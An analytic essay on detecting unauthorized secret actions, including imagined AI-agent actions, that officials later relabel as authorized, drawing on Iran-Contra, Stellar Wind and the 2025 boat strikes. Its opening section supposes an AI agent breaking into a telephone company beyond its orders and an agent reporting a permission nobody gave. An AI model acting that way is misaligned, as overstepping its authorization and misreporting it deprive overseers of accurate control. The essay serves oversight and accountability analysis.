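# Detecting AI actions that have been relabeled as legitimate security operations

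## What relabeling is, and how secrecy can hide it

Suppose a military AI agent is ordered to map a foreign defense ministry's networks, and it breaks into the network of a telephone company that the orders don't mention. Two days later, an official writes a memo saying the orders covered the telephone company too.

The example is imaginary, and no publicly confirmed case like it is known as of December 2026. An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, with little or no human approval of each step. US defense and intelligence agencies already use AI in their operations, and governments passed off unapproved secret activities as approved ones long before AI existed. Legislatures, courts and inspectors therefore need a way to find out that the memo is false when the orders, the memo and the agent's logs are all secret.

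### Authorization, and what relabeling is not

Relabeling means describing an action as an authorized operation when nobody had authorized it at the time. An authorization is a decision, by someone with the legal power to make it, to allow a particular action. A colonel cannot authorize an action if the law reserves that decision to the Secretary of Defense, and permission to enter a ministry's network does not extend to a telephone company's. An after-the-fact authorization is an approval or legal justification that someone produces after the action has begun.

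The memo in the example is relabeling. If the official had written "nobody approved this, and the Secretary now does", it would have been only an after-the-fact authorization. An after-the-fact authorization is also relabeling when someone backdates it or words it as though it came before the action.

Several legitimate practices can look like relabeling. One is emergency approval, because the paperwork comes late. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* governs covert action, which is activity meant to influence conditions abroad without revealing the government's role. The president must approve each covert action in a written decision called a finding. If there is no time to write one, the president may decide first, but someone must record the decision in writing when it is made and turn the record into a finding within 48 hours. The decision must still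 come before the action. Outside this emergency rule, a finding cannot approve something that has already happened.

Another emergency rule covers a class of restricted Pentagon programs called "alternative compensatory control measures". The Secretary of Defense must normally notify Congress's defense committees and wait 30 days before starting one. Under the U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures*, the Secretary may skip the wait if waiting would do exceptionally grave damage to national security, but must then tell the committees within 10 days that the program exists and started early, and justify the early start.

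Open ratification goes further, since the approval actually comes after the act. In the spring of 1861 Abraham Lincoln enlarged the US army and navy without Congress's consent. He told Congress so in July and asked it to approve, which it did by statute in August. This deceived nobody about the order of events, though one can object that it rewards acting first and asking later.

A cover story deceives outsiders rather than the officials who oversee the operation. After the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, NASA falsely announced that a weather research aircraft had gone missing, but President Eisenhower had approved the flight. A false account like this becomes a problem for oversight if it enters the government's own files.

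Honest error is the hardest case to distinguish from relabeling, because the definition of relabeling does not depend on motive. An analyst who misreads a target list and writes that the telephone company was on it produces the same false sentence as an analyst who lies. The difference usually shows only later, when the analyst who made an honest mistake sees the list again and corrects the record. If the people responsible know the facts and leave the sentence uncorrected, the error has become relabeling. An overseer can therefore establish that a label is false well before establishing why, and should probably work in that order.

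### Three situations involving AI

With AI in the picture, a false label can arise in three quite different ways, and they leave different evidence behind.

Officials may be using the memo to excuse an AI system's mistake. The agent went somewhere it should not have gone, and the memo lets them avoid an embarrassing report. The dates reveal this, because the original orders and the agent's logs were made when the action happened, before anyone needed to justify it, and the memo was written later.

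Officials may instead have used the AI system for something unlawful and called it routine. Dates are little help in detecting this, because the label can be older than the act. Every document may be properly signed and in the right sequence and still misdescribe what the system did, so an overseer would have to compare the activity with the category officials put it in. Automation may also reduce the number of witnesses, because work that once needed a room full of analysts, any of whom might have complained, could need only a few people.

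The false claim may instead start with the AI system. The agent's own report lists a permission that nobody gave, perhaps because the system treated a vague instruction as consent, and officials copy the claim into their reports in good faith. The remedy for the first case relies on the agent's log, which is now suspect. Making the log tamper-evident, so that later changes can be detected, doesn't help if the entry was false from the start. Officials can check the entry only against a record that the agent could not write to, such as the approving officer's own copy of the order.

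These can happen together. Officials who would like an excuse have little reason to check one they find in the agent's report.

### Levels, compartments and being read in

An overseer can get through several layers of secrecy and still not reach the records that matter. President Barack Obama's Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (2009), sets three levels of classification according to the harm that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause: "damage" to national security for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. To see classified information, a person needs a clearance at the right level, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know" the particular information.

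A compartment restricts access further. It is a body of secret information open only to named people, whatever their general clearance. Someone who has been formally admitted to a compartment has been "read in". A special access program is a formal version of the same idea. Under the executive order, only a few very senior officials can create one, and the number of people with access must be "reasonably small". An agency head can even limit access within the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the classification system, to the office's director and one other employee, or to the director alone for the most sensitive programs. So a committee lawyer or an auditor who has long held a Top Secret clearance may never learn a program's name.

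The same order forbids officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. It also encourages people with authorized access to challenge classifications they think are improper, and tells agencies to protect them from retribution. The order therefore prohibits using secrecy to protect the memo in the example, but both rules depend on someone inside the compartment who notices the problem and is willing to object. People outside, who might have the most reason to object, don't know there is anything to challenge.

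Congress has some protection of its own. Under the U.S. Code, the Pentagon may not start a special access program until 30 days after notifying the defense committees (the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both houses). Since 2021, the law has also barred the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence from cutting back those committees' access to classified programs. But the Secretary can, on national security grounds, leave details out of the regular reports and give them only to the chairman and senior minority member of each committee.

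### The label decides who hears about it

The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) shows that oversight depends heavily on what officials call an activity, as well as on its classification. Two operations that look identical on the ground can be reported to different committees, at different times, because officials call them by different names.

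| Label | Who in Congress receives notice | When |
|---|---|---|
| Covert action | Intelligence committees, or a smaller group of leaders | Before it starts, with exceptions |
| Other significant intelligence activity | Intelligence committees | Generally within 14 days after the agency decides that it is reportable |
| Sensitive military cyber operation | Defense committees | Within 48 hours after the operation |
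| Other offensive military cyber operation | Defense committees | Quarterly briefing |
| Operational preparation of the environment | Defense committees | Quarterly briefing on certain clandestine activities |

The last label covers military groundwork for possible future missions, such as reconnaissance. In a 2009 report quoted by the Congressional Research Service, members of the House complained that the Pentagon applied the label wherever "the slightest nexus of a theoretical, distant military operation might one day exist", and that the activities therefore often escaped oversight by the intelligence committees. The operations may well have been properly approved. The complaint therefore describes the choice of a convenient category, which falls short of relabeling, although the incentive is much the same.

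In cyber operations, a label can imply an approval that was never given. In 2018 Congress declared that clandestine military operations in cyberspace are "traditional military activity", which takes them out of the covert action law. The U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations* defines such an operation as one "authorized by the President or the Secretary", so an intrusion that neither of them authorized does not qualify. Calling it a clandestine military operation therefore asserts the missing approval, and also moves the matter to the defense committees and the slower timetable. The 48-hour notice may not apply either. The U.S. Code requires it only for operations "intended to achieve a cyber effect" that also meet further tests, such as a medium or high risk of political retaliation. An agent's unplanned action fits that language badly, since no one intended it.

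Even the people in charge can disagree about which label applied. In 2009, Secrecy News, a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, pointed out that Dennis Blair, then Director of National Intelligence, had told the Senate that the CIA's interrogation program was not a covert action. Former CIA director Michael Hayden had suggested that it was. If Blair was right, officials should not have limited notice of the program to a few congressional leaders.

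### What each overseer normally sees

By law, the two intelligence committees receive the finding before a covert action starts, and they can demand any material on it that an agency holds, including the legal basis. Agencies must also keep them "fully and currently informed" of other intelligence activities, but this duty is weaker than it sounds because the directive that implements it lets each agency decide which of its own activities it must report.

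The president may also limit notice of a covert action to the Gang of Eight, which consists of the chairs and senior minority members of the two intelligence committees and the party leaders of the House and Senate. The arrangement goes back to a 1980 law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (2013). Congress has since required the president to give the eight written reasons for the restriction, to renew those reasons or open the finding to the full committees within 180 days, and meanwhile to tell the other committee members that a restricted finding exists and describe it in general terms. Congress also requires a list of who received the finding and when. The list can help someone check later whether Congress was told, but it covers only actions that officials chose to treat as covert action.

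The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) approves and supervises certain US surveillance in secret, and it normally hears only from the government. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, explains that the government needs an order from the court to spy on a particular person under the oldest part of the surveillance law. Under Section 702, which covers foreigners overseas, the court periodically reviews the program's ground rules but issues no orders about individuals. The program targeted nearly 300,000 people in 2024. This account may be out of date, because DiMolfetta (2026), in *Pulte appointment threatens fragile spy powers deal*, reported in June that an extension of Section 702 was still in doubt. The court would not ordinarily review a break-in at a foreign telephone company for military purposes.

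Inspectors general audit and investigate their own departments with some legal independence, and federal law gives them a broad right to their departments' records. The Secretary of Defense and the CIA director can halt an inquiry on national security grounds, but Congress must then receive an explanation. Inspectors general may not know that a compartment exists, but those who gain access to one can compare orders, logs and memos directly, which most members of Congress cannot do.

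The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is an independent executive-branch body with access to classified information. It covers counterterrorism and the effects on civil liberties, so it would be more likely to see an AI tool that screens travelers than one that enters foreign networks. Its independence is also in dispute. President Trump fired two of its members without cause, and in November James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, was still urging a court to protect the board.

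In Britain, under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister's warrant for the most intrusive kinds of surveillance and hacking normally takes effect only after a judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, has approved it. In urgent cases the minister can issue the warrant first, and the commissioner must decide within three working days. No American judge has a similar say over covert actions. For acts abroad with no British connection, however, ministers can use the older Intelligence Services Act 1994, which requires no judge's approval beforehand and leaves the commissioners to inspect afterwards. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee generally looks at operations only once they are over, whereas the American committees are supposed to hear of a covert action before it begins. A false label in Britain would therefore mainly have to get past the commissioners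 and their inspectors, while one in the United States would mainly have to get past legislators who depend on what the agencies choose to send them.

### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, has made the best-known argument that AI will make all of this worse. She was deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council in 2021 and 2022 (Miller Center, *The Double Black Box*). The title of her 2025 book, *The Double Black Box*, refers to one box inside another. In the podcast of the same name (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), the outer box is the traditional secrecy around national security, and the inner box is the AI system, whose workings even its users and programmers generally cannot follow.

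Her own essay, Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, explains how the two compound each other. Oversight of secret activities was already weak, because Congress has few staff and limited expertise, and the courts mostly defer to the executive. *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026), which reports on a lecture by Deeks, adds that oversight is reactive, because members of Congress rely on information from the executive and judges must wait for someone to bring a case. AI increases what overseers need to know. They must understand whether the use of a particular tool complied with the law to judge whether an operation was lawful, and how good the system's recommendations were to judge whether a decision was sound. Blame is also harder to assign when an algorithm made the error, and officials who could already decline to explain themselves because the matter was classified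 can now add that nobody is able to explain the system. Deeks argues that secrecy encourages sloppiness and groupthink even in ordinary, well-meaning people.

The inner box does less to hide relabeling than one might expect. Reviewers can show that the memo about the telephone company is false without knowing why the agent chose that network. They need to know only what the agent entered, what the orders covered and when someone approved it, which they can establish from logs and documents. Most of the concealment comes from the outer box. The opacity of the system matters more narrowly, because it provides a respectable excuse that is difficult to disprove ("the system assessed the network as within scope") and makes the agent's own account of its permissions hard to check from the inside.

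Faiza Patel, who co-directs the liberty and national security program at the Brennan Center for Justice, reviewed the book in 2025 and accepted its diagnosis. She credits Deeks with the argument that Congress may not know how much autonomy a weapon had, or whether an intelligence report came from an AI tool, and so may not know which incidents deserve an investigation. Deeks wants to model new rules for AI on existing forms of oversight, but Patel doubts that these fit the technology. Notification laws are designed for a discrete set of identifiable actions, while an AI system that supports battlefield command may run continuously in the background.

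That objection is about more than drafting. Relabeling is detectable because an act and its approval each have a date, and one can check which came first. If a system runs continuously under a broad standing order, there may be no single act to date, and almost anything it does can later be described as part of what the order allowed, without anyone writing a false memo. In her review, Patel is also less hopeful than Deeks about outside checks. She thinks it unclear whether the FISC would demand details of training data and error rates unless Congress required them, and unlikely that technology companies would restrain agencies they are eager to supply.

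Patel does offer one piece of evidence on the other side. Congress has required the government to review important FISC opinions for release, and the published versions, though partly redacted, have let outsiders judge whether agencies followed the court's orders in programs that had been hidden for years. This suggests that the outer box can be partly opened without obvious disaster. The argument about the inner box is still mostly a forecast. Deeks and Patel describe what AI *will* do to oversight, and neither the essay nor the review presents a case in which a model's opacity kept an overseer from learning the truth.

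### Five questions for each case

No AI case has been confirmed, so the best evidence comes from older secret programs whose labels someone eventually managed to check against the facts. Five questions can be used to compare these programs with one another and with the AI incidents of 2026.

1. What did the officials, or the system, actually do? The answer has to come from somewhere other than the label.
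2. What did they call it, and when? A name chosen beforehand and a name chosen afterwards point to different situations.
3. Who could not see it? This includes people with high clearances whom nobody had read in, and people who received a briefing that left out the important part.
4. What contradicted the label? It might be a log, a dated draft, a witness or a second agency's copy of the same message.
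5. What changed afterwards? A new law or reporting duty may close the gap that hid the activity, or may close it only for activities that go by the old name.

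## Iran-Contra: an authorization signed after the act

On December 5, 1985, President Ronald Reagan signed a finding for a CIA operation that had ended eleven days earlier. This is probably the best-documented American case of approval after the act, and Congress rewrote the law on covert action largely because of the surrounding scandal. Most of the evidence comes from two investigations. The Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair (1987) held joint House and Senate hearings, and Independent Counsel Lawrence Walsh, a prosecutor appointed by a panel of judges to look for crimes, completed his final report in 1993.

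The scandal involved two secret operations. White House staff helped sell American weapons to Iran, despite an embargo, to try to free American hostages in Lebanon. They then spent some of the profits on the contras, rebels in Nicaragua whose military operations Congress had stopped funding. Lieutenant Colonel Oliver North, of the National Security Council (NSC) staff, ran both operations. The finding, the authorization signed after the act, concerned the arms sales to Iran.

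### A flight that needed a finding

In November 1985 Israel was ready to send Iran 80 American-made HAWK anti-aircraft missiles, which the United States would replace. Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, told Reagan about the plan beforehand and briefed him again during a summit in Geneva, where, according to Walsh, Reagan raised no objection. But nobody wrote a finding. McFarlane also told North to keep each replacement order under $14 million, because he believed larger orders would have to go to Congress.

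The missiles were supposed to change planes in a European country, whose government wanted a diplomatic note explaining the shipment and asked the US embassy about it. The embassy, which knew nothing about the shipment, replied that the United States had not authorized it. North then turned to Duane Clarridge, a senior CIA officer, whose office found an aircraft belonging to an airline that the CIA secretly owned. CIA officers abroad worked on the flight clearances. The plane reached Tehran late on November 24 with 18 missiles. They turned out to be a type the Iranians didn't want, and no hostages were released.

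In his cables, Clarridge described the cargo as spare parts for the oil industry. The airline said in a telex that it was medical supplies, and the pilot reportedly told ground controllers that he was carrying military equipment. An official of one country on the route complained about the conflicting stories. At this stage, the claim about oil parts was an ordinary cover story meant for foreigners.

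John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, heard about the flight the next morning. A subordinate told him that the cargo was oil equipment, but he was furious because he believed the CIA needed a finding before its airline could fly such a mission, whatever the cargo. McMahon testified that he asked the agency's general counsel, Stanley Sporkin, for a finding that would cover the flight retroactively. Sporkin remembered a vaguer request to look into the law. The officers who briefed Sporkin denied afterward that they had mentioned weapons, but Sporkin and his deputy remembered hearing about them, and the finding Sporkin drafted referred to munitions.

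### Two findings, one of them candid

According to Walsh's summary, the December finding described the CIA's work as part of an authorized effort to trade weapons for hostages, directed that Congress not be told, and tried to approve what the CIA had already done. The finding's last sentence declared "all prior actions" by US officials in support of the effort "hereby ratified".

This authorization came after the fact, but it was not yet relabeling. Nobody backdated it, and any reader would have learned from it that the approval was late, the cargo included arms and the purpose was to free hostages.

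Very few people could read the finding. Vice Admiral John Poindexter, who had just succeeded McFarlane, kept the signed original in his own office, according to *Paul B. Thompson*, the chapter of Independent Counsel Walsh's report about the NSC's general counsel. The finding later went into an envelope in Thompson's safe. The CIA had asked for it but never received a signed copy. In testimony published by Brown University, Poindexter recalled one or possibly two other retroactive findings from his White House years.

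Poindexter disliked the December finding because it made the policy look like a plain swap of arms for hostages. Reagan signed a draft of a broader finding on January 6, 1986, without realizing that it was a draft, and then signed the final version on January 17. The Los Angeles Times' *Text of Reagan ‘Finding’ That OKd Arms Sale* (1987) shows that its aims were a more moderate government in Iran, better intelligence and the release of the hostages. The finding also directed the head of the CIA "to refrain from reporting this Finding to the Congress" until Reagan ordered otherwise. He had not done so when the press broke the story nearly ten months later.

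The Associated Press introduced that text as a retroactive approval, but it has no clause about past actions. It could still mislead readers about the past, because anyone who saw only the January finding would assume that the arms sales had been properly approved. Charles Cooper of the Justice Department did roughly that. According to a document in the Reagan Library, he advised on November 12, 1986 that the sales were lawful so long as there was a finding. Five days later he read a draft chronology from the NSC staff and learned that Israel had shipped arms before January 17.

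### How the official account failed

No American overseer discovered either operation. On October 5, 1986, Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a cargo plane carrying supplies to the contras. They captured the one survivor, Eugene Hasenfus, and recovered papers from the wreckage that linked the flight to Americans at an air base in El Salvador. On November 3, a Lebanese magazine, *Al-Shiraa*, exposed the dealings with Iran, and the next day the speaker of Iran's parliament confirmed that an American delegation had visited Tehran. The House intelligence committee had come close to discovering the contra operation in August, when eleven of its members questioned North about it, but they dropped the matter after he lied to them.

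The relabeling came after the arms sales were exposed, when officials drew up chronologies of them. North testified that McFarlane replaced an accurate account of the November 1985 flight with the old cover story. In the new version, US officials had believed until January 1986 that the cargo was oil-drilling parts. Poindexter and CIA Director William Casey prepared to brief Congress with this account. Clair George, the CIA's head of operations, told congressional staff that the agency had not supported the initiative before 1986. The Independent Counsel pointed out that this was false.

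The change of date mattered because, if no official knew about the missiles until January 1986, everything the government had knowingly done came after a signed finding, or close enough to seem authorized. The government was now giving Congress a story invented to get a plane across foreign airspace as its account of its own conduct.

The December finding contradicted that account on every point. On November 21 Attorney General Edwin Meese told Poindexter that his staff would come to look at the files, and that afternoon Poindexter tore up the finding. He testified that Thompson had handed it to him and said, "They'll have a field day with this." Thompson first denied any knowledge of the finding, then gave a different account of the scene.

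Poindexter and North also tried to erase their computer messages. Poindexter, a computer expert, had set up a private channel between them that bypassed the rest of the staff. According to the Independent Counsel's *United States v. John M. Poindexter*, North deleted 736 messages in the last week of November and Poindexter deleted 5,012. But the White House kept back-up tapes for two weeks in case of accidental loss, and the agency that managed the system kept the tapes from November 15 onward, so investigators could read nearly everything. The trial evidence included a computer note of November 20, 1985, in which North gave Poindexter the details of the missile shipment before it happened.

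The back-ups worked because nobody had made them with an investigation in mind, and because the two men who wanted the messages gone did not control the tapes. Luck also helped, because if the scandal had broken a few weeks after the deletions, the tapes might already have been overwritten.

There was no other copy of the signed finding. In January 1987 the Los Angeles Times' *Casey Misled Panel on Iran, Report Claims* described a congressional staff report that judged the CIA's part in the November flight unlawful and dated the president's written approval only to January 1986. The staff's legal conclusion was right, but they had not seen the earlier finding. The CIA still had Sporkin's draft of it, and by April committee lawyers were asking witnesses about the draft, which could prove only that someone had wanted an approval. In May Poindexter told the lawyers, under a grant of immunity,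 that Reagan had signed the finding and that Poindexter had later destroyed it. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that Reagan said he did not recall signing it.

Congress had given Poindexter immunity for that testimony. A jury convicted him of five felonies in 1990, including obstructing Congress and making false statements to it, but an appeals court threw out the convictions because the testimony might have influenced the case. Walsh's lawyers had tried so hard to avoid hearing it that they did not learn about the torn finding until North described it at his own trial in 1989.

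Walsh complained in the Independent Counsel's *Executive Summary* that officials had withheld large volumes of notes written at the time of the events, including those of Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and Reagan's chief of staff. Investigators obtained many of the notes only in 1991 and 1992, too late for most prosecutions. President George H. W. Bush pardoned Weinberger and several others in December 1992.

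The legal defense also came after the fact. Once the 1985 shipments were exposed, the Justice Department took the position that they had been lawful. Walsh called this a "post hoc position" that did not match the advice Reagan had received at the time, when Weinberger told him that the shipments were illegal. According to Walsh, Meese said at a White House meeting on November 24, 1986 that the HAWK shipment was possibly illegal but that the president "didn't know". No court settled whether the shipments were legal, and Walsh found no credible evidence that Reagan had broken a criminal law.

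### From a directive to a statute

Reagan responded in 1987 with National Security Decision Directive 286, which prohibited retroactive findings and required findings to be in writing. A president can revise or revoke such a directive without asking Congress, as Alfred Cumming's *Covert Action* (2006), a Congressional Research Service report, points out. The investigating committees wanted a statute. They also wanted Congress to hear of every covert action no later than 48 hours after the finding, and each finding to lapse after a year unless the president renewed it.

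The Senate passed a 48-hour rule in 1988, but the House never voted on it. In 1990 both chambers passed a broader bill, and Bush pocket-vetoed it by declining to sign it after Congress had adjourned. He objected mainly that the negotiators' report on the bill interpreted "timely" notice as notice "within a few days", and that the bill treated a request to a foreign government or private citizen to carry out a covert action as a covert action itself. The second objection concerned a central feature of Iran-Contra, in which Israel and a private network had done much of the work.

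Congress dropped the text on third-party requests and restated its view of "timely fashion" in new report language. Bush signed the revised bill in August 1991 and said he was pleased that the duty to give notice had not changed in substance. The law banned retroactive findings but left out the deadline that would have exposed the January finding within two days.

### The conditions in § 3093

The 1991 rules are now in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, section 3093. Most of their conditions address something that went wrong in 1985 and 1986.

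The president must determine in a written finding that the action is necessary to support "identifiable foreign policy objectives" and important to national security. The finding must name every agency that will take a significant part and specify whether outsiders, such as a foreign government or a private company, will too. It cannot authorize anything that violates the Constitution or a statute. A companion provision, section 3094, bars agencies from spending money on a covert action before the finding exists, which gives auditors a second date to check. The payment for the aircraft would have come before the finding.

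**The 48-hour rule.** The president's emergency decision must be in writing within 48 hours of being made, so the exception would not have covered the November flight. Reagan approved the shipment before the plane took off, nobody recorded the decision as the rule would now require, and the finding came well over a week later.

The law bars a president from approving "any aspect" of a covert action after it has occurred. If a president had approved an intrusion into a defense ministry and an AI agent exceeded its orders by also breaking into a telephone company, a new finding could not cover the second break-in afterwards, even though the operation as a whole was lawful.

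Officials would more likely argue that the first finding had already covered it. The section has no rule on how narrow a finding must be, and it omits the one-year limit that the committees wanted. A broadly written finding could do much of what the retroactive clause did in 1985, but with an earlier date. The president must notify Congress of any "significant change" in an approved action, and agencies must report "significant failures". An honest agency would probably report the telephone company under one of those headings, but the agency is the first to judge whether either applies.

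**Notice to Congress.** Besides telling only the Gang of Eight, a president may give no prior notice at all, but must then inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. The statute does not define "timely", and the administration was already required to give timely notice when it hid the January finding for ten months. The law now requires that the chairman of each intelligence committee receive a signed copy of the finding, so tearing up the White House original would no longer destroy the record once Congress had been told. Before then, there may be no other copy.

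The section contains no criminal penalty. A violation would have to be discovered by other means, such as a false statement to Congress, an audit or a witness.

### What "traditional military activities" leaves out

These conditions apply only to covert action, the definition of which excludes intelligence collection, ordinary diplomacy, law enforcement and "traditional" military activities, along with routine support for them. The definition has no exception for particular tools, and the Congressional Research Service (2019) includes cyber capabilities when an agency uses them in a covert action. But an operation that counts as a traditional military activity needs no finding, so the ban on retroactive findings does not apply to it.

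The statute does not define the phrase, but the members of Congress who negotiated the 1991 bill explained it in an accompanying statement, which Cumming quotes. A US military commander must direct and control the activity. It must precede or accompany hostilities involving American forces that are either under way or "anticipated", and the US role in the overall operation must be apparent or due to be acknowledged publicly. Hostilities count as "anticipated" only if the top civilian command has already approved the activity or the planning for hostilities. So on the negotiators' reading, this label is also tied to the date of an approval, and an overseer could ask to see the approved plan.

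Support for a future operation was harder to classify. The Senate committee considered it routine for American personnel to hide weapons or rent a building in preparation for an openly acknowledged operation. Secretly recruiting foreigners to help, or secretly influencing their officials or public opinion, was not routine and would usually count as covert action. The classification depended on whether Americans acted alone, not on how far in advance they acted.

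This is the source of the long dispute over "Title 10" and "Title 50". Title 10 of the U.S. Code covers the armed forces, and Title 50 contains most of the law on intelligence, including section 3093. People in Washington use the numbers as shorthand for two systems of command and oversight, but the systems overlap, since the Secretary of Defense also runs several intelligence agencies.

The dispute grew after September 11, 2001. Some lawmakers worried that the Pentagon was building its own intelligence service and stretching the definitions of "traditional military activities" and "preparing the battlefield" to avoid the rules on covert action. Defense officials replied that they were doing more of the same work because troops needed more intelligence, and that soldiers pursuing stateless groups alongside local forces needed flexibility. Michael Hayden, then the CIA's director, conceded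 that the two kinds of mission had become harder to tell apart and expected to resolve overlaps case by case. Cumming asked whether a military operation could be "anticipated" years before any fighting, and whether a war on terrorism made the whole world a battlefield. If the answer to both is yes, almost no secret military operation against a suspected terrorist would seem to need a finding.

An operation labeled military is still subject to some controls. For example, a 2004 law that let special operations forces support foreign fighters against terrorism required notice to the defense committees within 48 hours and stated that it did not authorize covert action. But these are separate rules that each apply under their own conditions, and none is a general ban on approving a military operation after it has happened.

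### The boat strikes of 2025

The American strikes on alleged drug boats show how little the 1991 reform affects an openly military operation. On September 2, 2025, US forces destroyed a boat in the Caribbean and killed eleven people. President Trump announced the strike the same day and said the dead were members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang that the administration had designated a terrorist organization. More strikes followed in the Caribbean and then in the eastern Pacific.

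Trump reported the first strike to Congress in a letter dated September 4, within the 48 hours that the War Powers Resolution of 1973 allows after US forces enter hostilities. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the executive branch, reportedly signed its classified opinion on September 5, three days after the strike, though work on it had begun over the summer. Another notice to Congress, which became public in early October, described the campaign as part of a "non-international armed conflict" with drug cartels. At the end of October, Democratic senators were still demanding to see the opinion.

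If the reported date is right, the opinion justified the first strike after the fact and the later ones in advance. That would not mean that the first strike lacked an order. According to press reports in August, Trump had already signed a secret directive to use military force against certain cartels. Section 3093 would not have required anything more, because the United States acknowledged the strikes and military commanders carried them out. It also does not require the Justice Department to sign an opinion before a military operation begins.

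The administration argued that the cartels were armed groups whose drugs killed large numbers of Americans, and that the president, as commander in chief, could use force against them in self-defense. It said military and civilian lawyers had reviewed the operations. It also told Congress that the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit on unauthorized hostilities did not apply, because the people on the boats could not endanger American forces and the strikes were therefore not "hostilities".

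Critics, including many specialists in the law of war, answered that smuggling drugs is a crime, not an armed attack. They argued that the people on the boats were criminal suspects whom the navy or coast guard could have stopped and arrested. They also argued that Congress had authorized no war against them, and that a terrorist designation permits financial sanctions and prosecutions but not killing. They saw a contradiction in calling the campaign an armed conflict to justify the killing while denying that it involved hostilities.

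The date of the opinion is evidence of how carefully officials settled the law before they acted, but it cannot resolve this disagreement. An opinion signed on September 1 would have faced the same objection, that "armed conflict" was the wrong name for what the boats and the navy were doing.

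## The Stellar Wind surveillance program: overseers kept outside the compartment

Stellar Wind, the secret surveillance program that President George W. Bush began after the attacks of September 11, 2001, also started before the Justice Department had written an opinion on it. Unlike the November 1985 missile flight, the program had a signed authorization from the first day, and Bush renewed it dozens of times. But for more than two years the authorization did not describe everything the program collected, and very few overseers could see both the authorization and what was being collected.

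Most of the evidence comes from the inspectors general of the Justice and Defense Departments, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which ran the program. In July 2009 they published the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* and gave Congress a much fuller classified report. The government released a redacted copy of the classified report in 2015, after The New York Times sued for it.

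### What the program collected

The NSA intercepts foreign communications. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), it generally needed an order from the FISC, the secret surveillance court, to wiretap inside the United States. Soon after the September 11 attacks, CIA director George Tenet asked NSA director Michael Hayden what more the NSA could do. Hayden said it could do nothing more under its existing powers, and Tenet then asked what it could do with new ones.

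David Addington, Vice President Dick Cheney's lawyer, turned Hayden's answer into a presidential authorization, which Bush signed on October 4, 2001. Hayden advised on technical matters, but nobody else at the NSA helped draft it, not even the general counsel. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), Hayden could not recall seeing anyone from the Justice Department at the meetings. This mildly surprised him, but he assumed that someone was keeping the department informed.

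Officials sorted the collection into three "baskets". The first held the content of telephone calls and emails, mainly international ones in which one party had suspected links to terrorism. The other two held telephone and email metadata, which records who contacted whom and when, but not what they said. The NSA gathered metadata in bulk and searched it for contacts of suspected terrorists. In 2006 it estimated that its analysts would see about one in four million of the telephone records it held.

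Even Hayden had misread the first authorization. It allowed the NSA to intercept some calls between people who were both in the United States, and Hayden learned this only when Addington mentioned it during talks about the renewal. According to the inspectors general, Hayden told Addington the NSA would not collect such calls.

### Forty-three authorizations

Bush signed 43 authorizations between October 2001 and December 2006, at intervals of roughly 30 to 60 days. A Justice Department official told the inspectors general that the short terms were meant to ensure frequent review of the program's value.

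In practice, the review mostly concerned the terrorist threat. Before each renewal, CIA analysts wrote a memo about the danger of another attack. At first they were outside the compartment and did not know what the memo was for. Tenet's chief of staff then added a paragraph, originally supplied by the White House, that recommended the surveillance. If CIA lawyers thought a draft made too weak a case, they asked the analysts for more. Staff at the center that later took over the work called these documents "scary memos", and no intelligence chief refused to sign one.

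The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel then advised on whether the threat still justified searches without a warrant, and the attorney general certified the authorization "as to form and legality". Attorney General John Ashcroft certified the first one on the day he learned of the program. John Yoo, a deputy in the Office of Legal Counsel, had written memos about a hypothetical surveillance program, but his first opinion on the real one was dated November 2, the day Bush signed the second authorization. The Secretary of Defense had ordered the NSA to begin on October 8.

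Yoo conceded that the authorization was "in tension with FISA" but argued that Congress could not restrict the president's power to search without a warrant to protect national security. He also acknowledged that his opinion had not gone through the office's usual editing and review.

No law required the attorney general's certificate. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, thought it would reassure the NSA and the companies that cooperated. He added that, for "purely political considerations", the certificate would be valuable if Congress or an inspector general ever reviewed the program, so the White House was preparing a defense for overseers it had not yet given access to the program.

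### Who decided, and who waited

Bush personally decided which lawyers and other non-operational officials could enter the compartment, according to Gonzales. The NSA could admit the people who ran the program or used its results, but Hayden needed White House approval to admit a member of Congress, a FISC judge or the NSA's inspector general.

| Overseer | Date of admission |
|---|---|
| Attorney General John Ashcroft | October 4, 2001 |
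| NSA general counsel | October 4, 2001 |
| Leaders of the two intelligence committees (four people) | October 25, 2001 |
| James Baker, head of the Justice Department office that deals with the FISC | January 11, 2002 |
| Royce Lamberth, the FISC's presiding judge | January 31, 2002 |
| NSA inspector general | August 2002 |
| Jack Goldsmith, head of the Office of Legal Counsel | November 17, 2003 |
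| Prosecutors in terrorism cases | Mid-2004 |
| The other FISC judges | January 2006 |

The inspectors general list only three Justice Department officials outside the FBI who had access to the program before Yoo left in May 2003: Ashcroft, Yoo and Baker. Jay Bybee, who headed the Office of Legal Counsel until March 2003, was Yoo's supervisor, but the White House never gave him access and Yoo wrote the opinions without his knowledge. Deputy Attorney General Larry Thompson approved FISA applications and never gained access, even though Ashcroft requested it for him.

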